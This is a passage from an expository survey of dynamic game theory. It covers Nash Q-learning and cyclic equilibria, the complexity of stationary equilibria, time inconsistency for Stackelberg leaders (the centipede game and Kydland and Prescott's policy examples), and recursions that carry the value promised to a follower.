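Researchers in machine learning tried the iteration anyway, with some success. Q-learning is a method for a single player who does not know the rewards or the transition probabilities. The player keeps a table of action values Q(s, a), estimates of the payoff from taking action a in state s and playing well afterwards, and corrects the table after each move. Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to general-sum stochastic games. Each learner now keeps estimates for every joint action. After a move from s to s′ that pays player i the reward r, the learner shifts the estimate Q_i(s, a) towards

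r + γ · Nash_i(s′),

where Nash_i(s′) is player i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game that the current estimates define at s′. The 1998 paper already recommends the method for games with a unique equilibrium and says that other games need additional techniques.

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that the learning process converges if either of two conditions holds for every stage game that comes up during learning. Either every such game has an outcome that is best for all players at once, or every such game has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no player would lose if the others deviated. The learners must also use these equilibria for their updates.

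Both conditions work because they restore the bound from zero-sum tables. If every stage game has an outcome that is best for everyone, player i's payoff there is the largest entry in player i's table, which changes by no more than the entries do. For saddle points, take two stage games whose entries differ by at most d, and let player i use the mix from the first game's saddle point while the others use their mixes from the second's. In the first game, player i gets at least the saddle-point payoff, because only the others have deviated. In the second, player i gets at most the saddle-point payoff, because only player i has deviated. By symmetry, the two saddle-point payoffs differ by at most d, so with discounting the map from values to values is again a contraction.

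Most general-sum tables satisfy neither condition, and one of them has to hold for every table that the learning process produces. Hu and Wellman tested the method on two small grid games that violate the conditions. Learning converged every time in the first game, which has a single set of equilibrium action values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) replaced Nash equilibria with correlated ones, in which a shared signal coordinates the players. They too could prove convergence only for zero-sum games and games in which all players have the same payoffs.

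### A two-state game that never settles

Even when a game has only one stationary equilibrium, value iteration may be unable to reach it. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, using games where only one player has a choice at each state. In their example, Player 1 chooses at state 1, Player 2 chooses at state 2, and the discount factor is 3/4.

| State and action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
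|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. If Player 2 keeps, Player 1 wants to send and collect 3 at every later stage. If Player 1 sends, Player 2 wants to send back to collect the 3 at state 1 again. But then Player 1 prefers to keep, which makes Player 2 prefer to keep as well, and the cycle repeats. This is surprising for a game without hidden information or simultaneous moves. Hansen and Nie (2025) recall in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* that Shapley noted that zero-sum turn-based games always have optimal deterministic policies.

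In a stationary equilibrium both players must therefore mix, and each mixes only when indifferent. Keeping forever is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 to Player 1 at state 1, so sending must be worth 4 as well. That requires ¾ · V₁(2) = 4, where V₁(2) is Player 1's value at state 2, and so V₁(2) = 16/3. If Player 2 sends with probability q, then

V₁(2) = q · (0 + ¾ · 4) + (1 − q) · (3 + ¾ · 16/3) = 7 − 4q,

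which makes q = 5/12. The same calculation for Player 2 shows that Player 1 sends with probability 2/3.

At state 1, Player 1's action values are 4 for keeping and 4 for sending, and Player 2's are the same at state 2. Equal action values do not determine how a player should mix, because the right probability is the one that makes the *other* player indifferent. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005) show this in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* with a family of games in which a number x is added to Player 1's reward for sending and also to Player 1's reward when Player 2 keeps. For any x between −1 and 7/4, all the equilibrium action values stay the same, but q becomes 5/12 + x/3. With x = 1, Player 2 has to send with probability 3/4. An algorithm that derives its policy from the action values alone cannot distinguish these games. Zinkevich and colleagues mention that storing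 the state values as well might avoid the problem, since V₁(2) does depend on q, but they knew of no algorithm that did so.

Value iteration also fails in a more visible way. Start with all values at 0 and let each player pick the better action at their own state in every round:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's values at states 1 and 2 | Player 2's values at states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
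| 1 | keep | keep | 1.00, 3.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | send | keep | 2.25, 5.25 | 3.75, 1.75 |
| 3 | send | send | 3.94, 1.69 | 4.31, 2.81 |
| 4 | keep | send | 3.95, 2.95 | 3.23, 3.23 |
| 5 | keep | keep | 3.96, 5.21 | 2.43, 3.43 |
| 6 | keep | keep | 3.97, 6.91 | 1.82, 3.57 |
| 7 | send | keep | 5.18, 8.18 | 5.68, 3.68 |

Each player's choice depends only on the gap between that player's two values. Sending is better when the other state's value is higher by more than 4/3. After round 7 the gaps are 3 for Player 1 and 2 for Player 2, the same as after round 2, so the choices in rounds 3 to 7 repeat forever. No round produces a tie, so no rule for selecting equilibria could change the outcome.

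Zinkevich and colleagues proposed accepting the cycle as the solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players repeatedly go through a fixed list of stationary policies in order, and no player can gain by deviating at any point. The list does not depend on what anyone has done, so it contains no threats. The last round of value iteration corresponds to the first stage of play, so the players go through the cycle in reverse. In the example, the cycle has five steps, and in the long run Player 1's value at state 1 varies between about 5.2 and 6.8, while Player 2's value at state 2 varies between about 4.3 and 4.7. These values are always higher than the 4 that each player gets at their own state in the stationary equilibrium.

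Cycles are also common outside hand-made examples. Zinkevich and colleagues generated a thousand random turn-based games for each size from two to five states. Value iteration ended in a stationary policy or a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of them. Of the games in which it did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. They also tested games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per player. In 26% of these, none of the selection rules they tried led to a stationary equilibrium. One of the rules found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of all the simultaneous-move games.

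Fink's theorem still guarantees a stationary equilibrium in all of these games because they are discounted. Without discounting, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) describes a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic.

### How hard stationary equilibria are to compute

Other algorithms might find the stationary equilibria that value iteration misses, but complexity theorists have since given good reasons to doubt that any can do so quickly in general. The relevant class, PPAD, consists of problems that always have a solution. A typical one is to find an approximate fixed point of a continuous function, which exists by Brouwer's theorem. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for one.

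*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (2022) showed that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a stationary equilibrium in which no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. PPAD-hardness follows immediately because a game with one state and a discount factor of 0 is an ordinary matrix game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game was already known to be PPAD-complete.

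The other half, that stochastic games are no harder than this, took more work, because proofs based on Kakutani's theorem do not generally place a problem in PPAD. The paper replaces Fink's sets of best responses with a function. Write g(a) for the amount by which action a beats the player's current value at a state, or 0 if it doesn't. The function changes the probability π(a) to

(π(a) + g(a)) / (1 + Σ g(b)),

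where the sum runs over the player's actions b at that state. Probability moves towards actions that would pay more, and it stops moving only when no action would. The paper then bounds how fast the function can change and shows that an approximate fixed point is an approximate equilibrium.

That hardness comes from the matrix games inside the stochastic game, not from the transitions between states. In one-shot games, a weaker solution concept called coarse correlated equilibrium avoids it, because a linear program can find such an equilibrium efficiently. In this equilibrium, a device draws a joint action and recommends to each player their part of it, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the device while the others follow it.

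Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, showed that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns, a constant discount factor and a constant permitted error. This holds if the equilibrium conditions apply from every starting state. If they apply only on average over the starting state, hardness at a constant error depends on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture.

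When the players take turns, every stage game is trivial because only one player acts, and that player picks the best action. A correlating device then has nothing to correlate, so correlated equilibria amount to Nash equilibria. All the difficulty must therefore come from requiring the same behaviour at every visit to a state.

Hansen and Nie's simpler proof shows why the problem is hard. They build a game that imitates a logical circuit, with one state for each wire. The probability of action 1 at a state represents the signal on that wire. For a NOT gate, Player 1 at state v can take action 1, which leads to a fixed payment, or action 0, which leads to Player 2's state u. There Player 1 earns 1 whenever Player 2 takes action 1. Player 1 prefers to go to u only when Player 2 takes action 1 often enough, so the signal at v is low when the signal at u is high, and high when it is low. Wires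 can form loops, and a stationary equilibrium then has to be consistent all the way round, much as in the two-state game of keeping and sending. With a discount factor of 1/2 and payoffs between 0 and 1, the problem is PPAD-hard for any permitted error below about 0.0006.

Hansen and Nie also proved that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is in PPAD, and hence PPAD-complete. So such a game with rational data always has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities. This does not extend to three players, since they constructed three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

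A single linear program solves zero-sum games in which one player controls all the transitions. For general-sum games of this kind, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete, even with two players and two actions each. The problem becomes easy if the player who controls the transitions has no influence on the rewards.

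Their result also bears on Shapley's method of proof. Farina and colleagues consider proving that these equilibria exist by recasting the problem as a zero-sum stochastic game and using Shapley's contraction. This fails because the equilibrium conditions link the states, so the problem does not split into one condition per state. A proof by a well-behaved contraction would also place the problem in CLS, a smaller class whose problems can all be solved by local search as well. Every problem in PPAD would then reduce to local search, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. So stationary equilibria probably do not admit such a contraction.

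### What a clock makes easier

The hardness results mostly disappear if players may use non-stationary Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and the number of stages played. To find an approximate equilibrium in these policies, one can solve the first H stages by backward induction and let the players do anything afterwards. A player can then gain by deviating only through payoffs after stage H, which discounting makes small when H is large.

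In the two-state game, the payoffs after stage H are worth at most 12 · (3/4)^H in total, so with H = 25 no player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating. The calculation takes 25 rounds of value iteration, each of which picks the better of two actions at two states. Although these rounds failed to converge above, they produce approximate equilibria in which players change their behaviour from stage to stage.

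This works for every turn-based game, although finding a stationary equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard. When the players move simultaneously, solving a linear program at each state and stage gives a non-stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Letting strategies depend on the stage does not, in general, make Nash equilibria of simultaneous-move games easier to compute, because each stage may still contain a hard matrix game.

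Letting policies depend on the clock also helps players who must learn the game as they play. Daskalakis and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns a non-stationary coarse correlated equilibrium from an amount of experience polynomial in the number of players, whereas earlier methods for Markov policies needed exponentially much. In games with a single controller, Farina and colleagues point out that one shared random draw before the first stage can replace the clock. The draw assigns each player a deterministic stationary policy to follow throughout the game, and standard learning methods find a suitable distribution efficiently. Because the draw happens only once, the players' actions at different states can be correlated, which is impossible with a fresh draw at every visit.

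## The 1970s: why a leader's best plan cannot be found by working backwards

Working backwards from the last stage finds an equilibrium of any finite game. But if one player can commit to a whole plan at the start, this procedure can fail to find that player's best plan, even in a game with only four moves and no randomness.

### The centipede game

In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it go on. In the version below, the leader has moves 1 and 3 and the follower has moves 2 and 4. The game ends at move 4 if play gets that far.

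| Game ends at | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 (leader stops) | 1 | 0 |
| Move 2 (follower stops) | 0 | 2 |
| Move 3 (leader stops) | 3 | 1 |
| Move 4 (follower stops) | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction starts at move 3, where the leader gets 3 by stopping and 2 by going on, so the leader stops. At move 2 the follower therefore gets 2 by stopping and 1 by going on, so the follower stops. At move 1 the leader then gets 1 by stopping and 0 by going on, so the leader stops. The leader gets 1 and the follower gets nothing, although both would do better if the game ended at move 3 or move 4.

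Now suppose the leader can commit to never stopping. The follower gets 2 by stopping at move 2 but 4 by stopping at move 4, so the follower continues at move 2 and the leader gets 2.

The leader does better with a random plan. Suppose the leader commits to stopping at move 3 with probability q. A follower who goes on at move 2 expects q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q, which is at least 2 as long as q is at most 2/3. The leader then expects 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, which grows with q, so the best choice is q = 2/3. The follower is indifferent at that point, and if ties are broken in the leader's favour, the leader gets 8/3, or about 2.67.

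The leader will want to break this plan at move 3. By then the follower has already gone on, and the leader cannot change that. Stopping for certain brings 3, while following the plan brings 8/3 on average. At move 1 the leader preferred the plan, which was worth 8/3, to stopping, which was worth only 1. The payoffs and the leader's patience have not changed, but the plan that was best for the leader at the start is no longer best, which is called time inconsistency.

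A leader who announces the plan but cannot keep to it can do worse than a leader with no plan. If the follower expects the leader to stop at move 3, the follower stops at move 2 and the leader gets 0.

Bellman's principle of optimality rules this out for a single decision-maker, whose later choices do not affect what happens earlier. In the centipede, changing "stop with probability 2/3" to "stop" raises the leader's payoff once move 3 is reached from 8/3 to 3, but it cuts the probability of reaching move 3 from 1 to 0. A recursion that assigns to each position the most the leader can get from there gives move 3 a value of 3, whereas the leader's payoff from there under the best plan is 8/3.

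### Control theory and economic policy

Control theorists ran into the problem in the early 1970s. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, studied leaders and followers whose actions may depend on the state of the game as well as on time. They noted that such strategies are hard to determine and illustrated their properties with a two-stage game.

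Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, cites that paper for the central result. Once the leader has fixed a strategy, the follower has an ordinary optimisation problem, and the principle of optimality holds for the follower as long as the leader keeps to that strategy. The principle does not hold in general for the leader. Cruz also describes a leader who may replan at certain dates and does so whenever a new plan lowers the remaining cost. Such a leader may carry out only the first interval of each plan before replacing it, so the strategies may fluctuate.

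The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same thing in government policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they argued that a government that always does what is best in the current situation will generally not achieve the best outcome, even if everyone agrees on the goal and the government understands the economy perfectly. This happens, they wrote, because people, unlike nature, anticipate what the government will do and act on it.

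Their proof needs only two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. The government wants to maximise a social objective S that depends on all four. If it chooses π₂ only when period 2 arrives, x₁ is already in the past, and the best choice satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

If it chooses π₂ in advance, the condition gets another term:

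∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The new term measures how the prospect of π₂ changes what people do beforehand. It is zero only if that prospect has no effect on x₁, or if a change in x₁ has no effect on the objective. Otherwise the optimal policy differs from the one Kydland and Prescott call consistent, which is the best policy at each date given the past.

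One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would not build there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People know this, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. Here x₁ is the number of houses and π₂ is the flood protection. The government would do better if it could commit to not protecting the houses, or if a law prohibited building houses there.

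The same mechanism can produce inflation that benefits nobody. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the government minimises the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. If people expect no inflation, the government's best response is 2.5% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 2.5%. People who foresee this expect more inflation, and the government then chooses even higher inflation. Expectations and policy agree only at 5% inflation, where unemployment is back at 5%. A government that had committed to zero inflation would have had the same unemployment rate.

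Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that kept re-optimising an investment tax credit. In each round the government took firms' investment behaviour as given and computed the best policy, and the firms then adapted to it. The process usually converged to a consistent policy, but in every such case Kydland and Prescott found a simple rule that did better. In one run, performance improved for two rounds and then fell until it was worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another run the process never converged, and the economy fluctuated more with each round.

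Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory could not be applied to economic planning when people's expectations are rational. From 1980 onwards, recursions with promised values qualified that conclusion. Kydland and Prescott also linked the problem to games in a footnote, where they called the policymaker the dominant player and cited Kydland's 1975 work, which had found the same inconsistency in games with a dominant player.

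### Three different problems

Researchers in this period distinguished three versions of the leader's problem. In open-loop commitment, the leader fixes an action for every date before the game starts, knowing only the initial state. In closed-loop commitment, the leader fixes a rule that can base each action on all the states observed so far. In the feedback solution, the leader commits for one stage at a time, after seeing the current state.

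A small example shows how closed-loop commitment differs from the other two. A worker (the follower) decides whether to do a job that costs the worker 1 and brings the employer (the leader) 3. The employer then chooses how large a bonus to pay.

- With open-loop commitment, the employer fixes the bonus in advance and pays it whether or not the worker does the job. The worker therefore has no reason to do it, and the best bonus is 0. The employer gets 0.
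- With closed-loop commitment, the employer can promise a bonus of 1 if the worker does the job and nothing otherwise. The worker breaks even and, with ties broken in the leader's favour, does the job. The employer gets 2.
- In the feedback solution, the employer decides on the bonus after the job and pays nothing. The worker foresees this and refuses, so the employer gets 0.

The closed-loop rule works because the state records whether the worker did the job. If the state leaves out such facts, the leader may have to remember past actions. In the centipede, open-loop and closed-loop commitment are equally good because there is only one way to reach move 3.

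Open-loop commitment is the easier of the two to compute. Staňková and De Schutter (2011) note in *Stackelberg Equilibria for Discrete-Time Dynamic Games* that one can write the payoffs as functions of the two action sequences and treat the game as one large one-shot game. This becomes unwieldy when there are many stages. If the payoffs are smooth, one can instead describe the follower's best response with a sequence of costates, which measure how much a small change in the next state affects the follower's payoff.

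The leader's best plan has to fit the sequences of states and costates at once, so the leader cannot simply start at one end. One computes the state forwards from its known initial value and the costate backwards from the end, where it is zero because nothing follows.

Closed-loop commitment is harder because the follower responds to an entire rule, including what it prescribes in states that play will never reach. Staňková and De Schutter explain that there is in general no formula for the follower's best response to every possible rule. They instead start with the outcome that would be best for the leader if the follower cooperated, which is an upper bound on what the leader can get from any commitment. They then look for a rule under which the leader plays its part in that outcome as long as the follower does the same, and punishes the follower otherwise. If the punishment is severe enough,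 the leader achieves the upper bound, but the rule may jump abruptly between reward and punishment, so methods that assume smooth strategies can miss it.

Restricting the leader to simple rules does not remove the time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott looked for the best policy among linear rules that depend only on the current state. The best rule depended on the initial state, so a government that chose again a period later would generally choose a different one.

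### A recursion for one stage at a time

The feedback solution does have a recursion. Write V_L(s, t) and V_F(s, t) for the leader's and the follower's values in state s at stage t, and set both to 0 after the last stage. Suppose the values at stage t + 1 are known. If the leader commits to a at stage t and the follower answers with b, player i, who is either L or F, gets

Q_i(s, a, b) = r_i(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) V_i(s′, t + 1).

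The follower chooses the answer b*(a) that maximises Q_F(s, a, b). The leader, who anticipates this, gets

V_L(s, t) = max over a of Q_L(s, a, b*(a)),

and V_F(s, t) is the follower's payoff from the same pair of choices. Each stage is thus a one-shot leader-follower game, like the matrix in the first section. Cruz gives this recursion for costs instead of payoffs and without chance or discounting. He suggested the name "Stackelberg equilibrium strategy" for its solution, since engineers often use "closed-loop" and "feedback" interchangeably.

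The leader never wants to break a feedback plan, because each stage's choice is already the best one given what the leader will do later. But the recursion treats the values at stage t + 1 as fixed when it solves stage t, so the leader cannot accept a lower payoff at stage t + 1 to change what the follower does at stage t. The recursion therefore finds what a leader can achieve without making binding promises about later stages, which a leader with full commitment can make.

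In the centipede the recursion gives 1, the same value as backward induction, because only one player acts at each move and committing to a single move is the same as making it. This value can be far below that of full commitment. If the leader's payoffs at moves 3 and 4 were 300 and 200 instead of 3 and 2, the recursion would still give 1, while the best commitment would give about 267.

Leading one stage at a time can even be worse than not leading. Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) credit Simaan and Cruz with introducing the feedback solution for multi-stage games and with an example in which the leader does no better than in a Nash equilibrium where both players see only the current state and the date.

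A simple game shows how leading can hurt the leader. In the leader-follower matrix from the first section, simultaneous play gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, while the leader's best commitment gives the leader 3.5 and the follower 0.5. The game adds an earlier stage in which the follower may decline to play the matrix. If the follower declines, the follower gets 0.75 and the leader gets 0.

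If the players move simultaneously in the matrix, the follower enters and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits at that stage, the follower expects only 0.5 from entering and declines, so the leader gets 0. A leader who could commit before the follower's decision would promise to play U with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. The follower would then expect 0.75 from entering and, with ties broken in the leader's favour, would enter, giving the leader 3.25. But once the follower had entered, the leader would again prefer a probability of 1/2.

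### Stopping games

In *Stackelberg Stopping Games* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang and Zhou study leader-follower games in which each player only decides when to stop, as in the centipede. They compare two ways for the leader to deal with time inconsistency. With a precommitment strategy, the leader chooses the plan that is best as judged at the starting date and keeps to it. A time-consistent equilibrium treats the leader at each date as a separate player, who has no reason to deviate if the later ones follow the plan. When the last date is fixed, this equilibrium is the feedback solution.

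In their example, a sponsor leads and a developer follows. Either can end a joint project at date 0 or 1. If neither does, they complete it at date 2. Before deciding, the developer sees whether the sponsor is stopping at the current date.

| Sponsor's plan | Developer's best response | Sponsor gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at date 0 | Let the sponsor stop alone | 3 | 3 |
| Stop at date 1 | Withdraw at date 0 | 2 | 3 |
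| Complete the project | Stay until date 2 | 4 | 4 |

The sponsor's best plan at date 0 is to complete the project and get 4. But at date 1 the sponsor can get 5 by stopping, because the developer's best response is then to stop too and accept 2. The developer could have had 3 by withdrawing at date 0, so if the sponsor would stop at date 1, the developer withdraws at date 0 and leaves the sponsor with 2. The time-consistent sponsor therefore stops at date 0 and gets 3.

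A sponsor who can commit can gain by randomising. If the sponsor stops at date 1 with probability q, the developer expects 4 − 2q from staying, and the sponsor expects 4 + q if the developer stays. Zhang and Zhou assume that an indifferent developer withdraws at the earliest opportunity. The developer therefore stays only if q is below 1/2, and the sponsor can get arbitrarily close to 4.5 but never reach it. At exactly 1/2, the sponsor's payoff drops to 2. If an indifferent developer stayed instead, q = 1/2 would earn the sponsor 4.5. A time-consistent sponsor gains nothing from randomising in a game with a fixed last date, because at each date one of the two actions is at least as good as any mix.

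Zhang and Zhou also show where the usual derivation of a Bellman equation breaks down. Suppose the leader does not stop in state x. If the follower stops, the leader gets g(x); if the follower goes on, the leader gets the discounted value of the next state. A Bellman equation would replace the next state's value with the highest value the leader can get there. But the follower decides whether to stop by looking at the leader's entire future plan, so changing that plan to reach the highest value may change the follower's decision now. The leader therefore cannot optimise the present and the future separately. Zhang and Zhou restore a recursion by adding the follower's continuation value to the state, an approach that goes back to the promised values described in the next section.

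Time-consistent plans raise a separate problem when the game has no last date. Zhang and Zhou call a stationary random stopping policy an exact equilibrium if the leader never gains by changing a single decision, while the follower always stops at the earliest optimal date. They prove by an example with three states and a large number K that some games have no exact equilibrium. The table shows the payoffs for K = 100.

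| State | If the leader stops first: leader, follower | If the follower stops first: leader, follower |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 101 | 10,000, 100 |
| b | 100, 2 | 101, 1 |
| c | 1, 10,001 | 2, 10,000 |

Each player would rather have the other stop. Let both discount factors be 0.9. From a, the game moves to a or b with equal probability; from b or c, it moves to each of the three states with probability 1/3. The leader never stops in a or c, because stopping there yields only 1, which is always less than the value of waiting. The follower always stops in c to receive 10,000. The only choice left is what the leader does in b.

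Suppose the leader always stops in b. The follower then has little to wait for in a and stops there, which gives the leader 10,000. But then waiting in b is worth about 3,000 to the leader, far more than the 100 from stopping. Now suppose the leader never stops in b. The follower then waits in both a and b until the game reaches c, where the leader gets only 2. Waiting in b is then worth only about 1.3 to the leader, who would rather stop for 100.

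The leader would therefore have to randomise in state b, which requires it to be indifferent between stopping and waiting there. It is indifferent only if state a is worth about 231 to it. But a is worth 10,000 to the leader if the follower stops there and about 82 if the follower waits. The follower cannot randomise between the two, because the rule is that it stops at the earliest optimal date, so no exact equilibrium exists.

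Dropping that rule solves the problem, because the follower may then randomise in a when indifferent. The game has exactly one equilibrium of this kind. With the numbers above, the leader stops in b with probability about 0.96, and the follower stops in a with probability about 0.008. Zhang and Zhou prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the number of states is finite. The proof can use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as in Fink's theorem for simultaneous moves, but it provides no contraction that could be iterated to find the equilibrium.

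It is not known whether such an equilibrium always exists when there are infinitely many states, but Zhang and Zhou show that approximate ones do. They give the follower a small bonus for randomising, proportional to a number λ, so that the follower's behaviour changes smoothly with the leader's policy instead of jumping at a tie. The modified game always has an equilibrium. If λ is below (1 − δ)ε/log 2, where δ is the follower's discount factor, then in the original game the follower can gain at most ε by responding differently, and the leader gains nothing by changing a single decision.

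## Recursions that carry the value promised to the follower, from 1980

In the centipede game, the leader's best plan gives the follower an expected payoff of 2 from move 3 on, but at move 3 the leader has an incentive to break the plan. If the leader treats the 2 as a promise to be kept, deviating brings no gain, because every continuation that gives the follower 2 from move 3 on gives the leader 8/3.

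Bellman handled problems that depend on their history by enlarging the state. Here the enlarged state consists of the position and the promised value, which is the payoff the leader owes the follower from that point on.

Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *Dynamic optimal taxation, rational expectations and optimal control*, offered a recursive method for finding the best tax plan, three years after they had declared control theory unfit for economic planning. The working-paper version, *Dynamic Optimal Taxation*, describes the method as new because it computes the constraint set recursively as well as the value function. In an ordinary Markov decision process the available actions are known from the start, but a leader may make only promises that some later plan can keep, and finding those promises takes a separate recursion. Kydland and Prescott saw little hope that a government would ever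 carry out the optimal plan, since it would be tempted to abandon it later.

### The equation and its constraints

Let F(s, w) be the most that the leader can get from state s while giving the follower exactly w. Suppose for now that both players see the state and, after each stage, both actions. At each stage the leader chooses a probability x(a) for each of the leader's own actions and an action b that the follower is meant to take. The leader also chooses a promise w′(a, b̂, s′) for every action b̂ that the follower might actually take and every next state s′. Then

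F(s, w) = max Σ x(a) [ r_L(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) F(s′, w′(a, b, s′)) ],

where the outer sum runs over the leader's actions and the inner one over the next states. The promise-keeping constraint requires the plan to deliver what the leader owes:

Σ x(a) [ r_F(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) w′(a, b, s′) ] = w.

The incentive constraint ensures that the follower has no reason to choose another action. For every b̂,

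Σ x(a) [ r_F(s, a, b̂) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b̂) w′(a, b̂, s′) ] ≤ w.

Finally, every promise w′(a, b̂, s′) must lie in W(s′), the set of values the leader can deliver from s′. The condition also covers promises that follow a deviation, so the leader cannot threaten the follower with a payoff that no plan would produce.

The incentive constraint only has to rule out deviations in a single stage, because each promise already equals the highest value the follower can get from the next state on.

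Once W is known, the leader faces a one-player problem whose state is the pair (s, w). The equation for F is an ordinary Bellman equation, and discounting makes its right-hand side a contraction. So a leader with full commitment has a recursion in a discounted game with public actions, but the state includes a continuous variable, w.

At the start, the leader has made no promise and can choose the w that maximises F(s, w) for the initial state. At every later stage, w is the value the leader has already promised. A leader who re-optimised at each stage would choose w afresh, which is the time inconsistency from the 1970s.

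The procedure for finding W starts with an interval in each state wide enough to contain every possible payoff. Each round keeps only the values w for which the leader can satisfy all the constraints with promises from the previous round's intervals. The intervals shrink towards W(s).

When all actions are public, this iteration splits into two familiar ones. The leader holds the follower's payoff down by always promising the lowest deliverable value, so the lower end ℓ(s) of W(s) satisfies

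ℓ(s) = min over x of max over b of Σ x(a) [ r_F(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) ℓ(s′) ].

This is Shapley's equation for a zero-sum game in which the leader aims only to minimise the follower's payoff. The upper end comes from the Markov decision process in which both players maximise the follower's payoff. The leader can also give the follower any value in between, because the follower's best payoff varies continuously as the leader moves from one extreme plan to the other.

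### The centipede game with promises

The centipede has no discounting and only one possible next position, so its functions are short enough to write out. As before, stopping at move 3 with probability q gives the follower w = 4 − 3q and the leader 2 + q. As q runs from 1 to 0, w runs from 1 to 4. Substituting q = (4 − w)/3 gives the leader's payoff in terms of the promise:

F(w) = 2 + (4 − w)/3.

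At move 2 the follower can get 2 by stopping, so it goes on only if the value it is promised for move 3 is at least 2. At move 1 the leader can stop, go on, or randomize between the two.

| Position | Deliverable promises w | Most the leader can get |
|---|---|---|
| Move 3 | 1 to 4 | 2 + (4 − w)/3 |
| Move 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 + (4 − w)/3 |
| Move 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 + 5w/6 up to w = 2, then 2 + (4 − w)/3 |

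The leader has no promise to keep at move 1, so it picks the best entry in the last row, which is w = 2. This gives 8/3, the value of the best commitment.

The table also shows that the leader's best promise is w = 2 at move 1 but w = 1 at move 3, so the leader is tempted to break the plan.

### Actions that the leader cannot see

The follower's action is often hidden, as when an employer sees how a project turned out but not how hard anyone worked on it. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, studied an endless relationship of this kind between a principal, who leads, and an agent, who follows. According to Lambert's slides of the same title, each period's output in the model comes from a probability distribution that depends on the agent's action.

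A contract can make today's pay depend on the whole record of past output. Spear and Srivastava showed that the agent's expected discounted utility is a sufficient summary of that record. With this number as the state, the optimal contract follows the same rule in every period, and the infinite-horizon problem reduces to a static one.

A small example shows how the summary works. Working costs an employee 1, and a job succeeds with probability 0.8 if the employee works and 0.4 otherwise. The employer sees only success or failure. Suppose the employer pays nothing now, but promises the employee w₁ from the next period on after a success and w₀ after a failure, with a discount factor of 0.9. The employee works if

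0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) × (w₁ − w₀) ≥ 1,

so the two promises must differ by at least 2.78. If the employer currently owes the employee 5, promise-keeping requires

−1 + 0.9 × (0.8 w₁ + 0.2 w₀) = 5.

With the smallest allowed difference, a success raises the debt from 5 to w₁ = 7.22 and a failure lowers it to w₀ = 4.44. The next period starts from the new debt, regardless of how the debt reached 5.

Hidden effort also makes some promises useless. Suppose the employee can always quit and get 0, so no promise can be negative. The smallest promises that motivate work are then w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 2.78, which are worth 1 to the employee today. An employer who could see the effort would promise 1.11 for working and nothing for shirking, and the employee would work for a total value of 0, so this employer loses 1 by not seeing the effort.

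### Nobody can commit

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990) applied similar reasoning to repeated games in which no player can commit and players observe each other's actions only imperfectly. In these games every player has an incentive constraint, and a promise is a vector with one payoff for each player.

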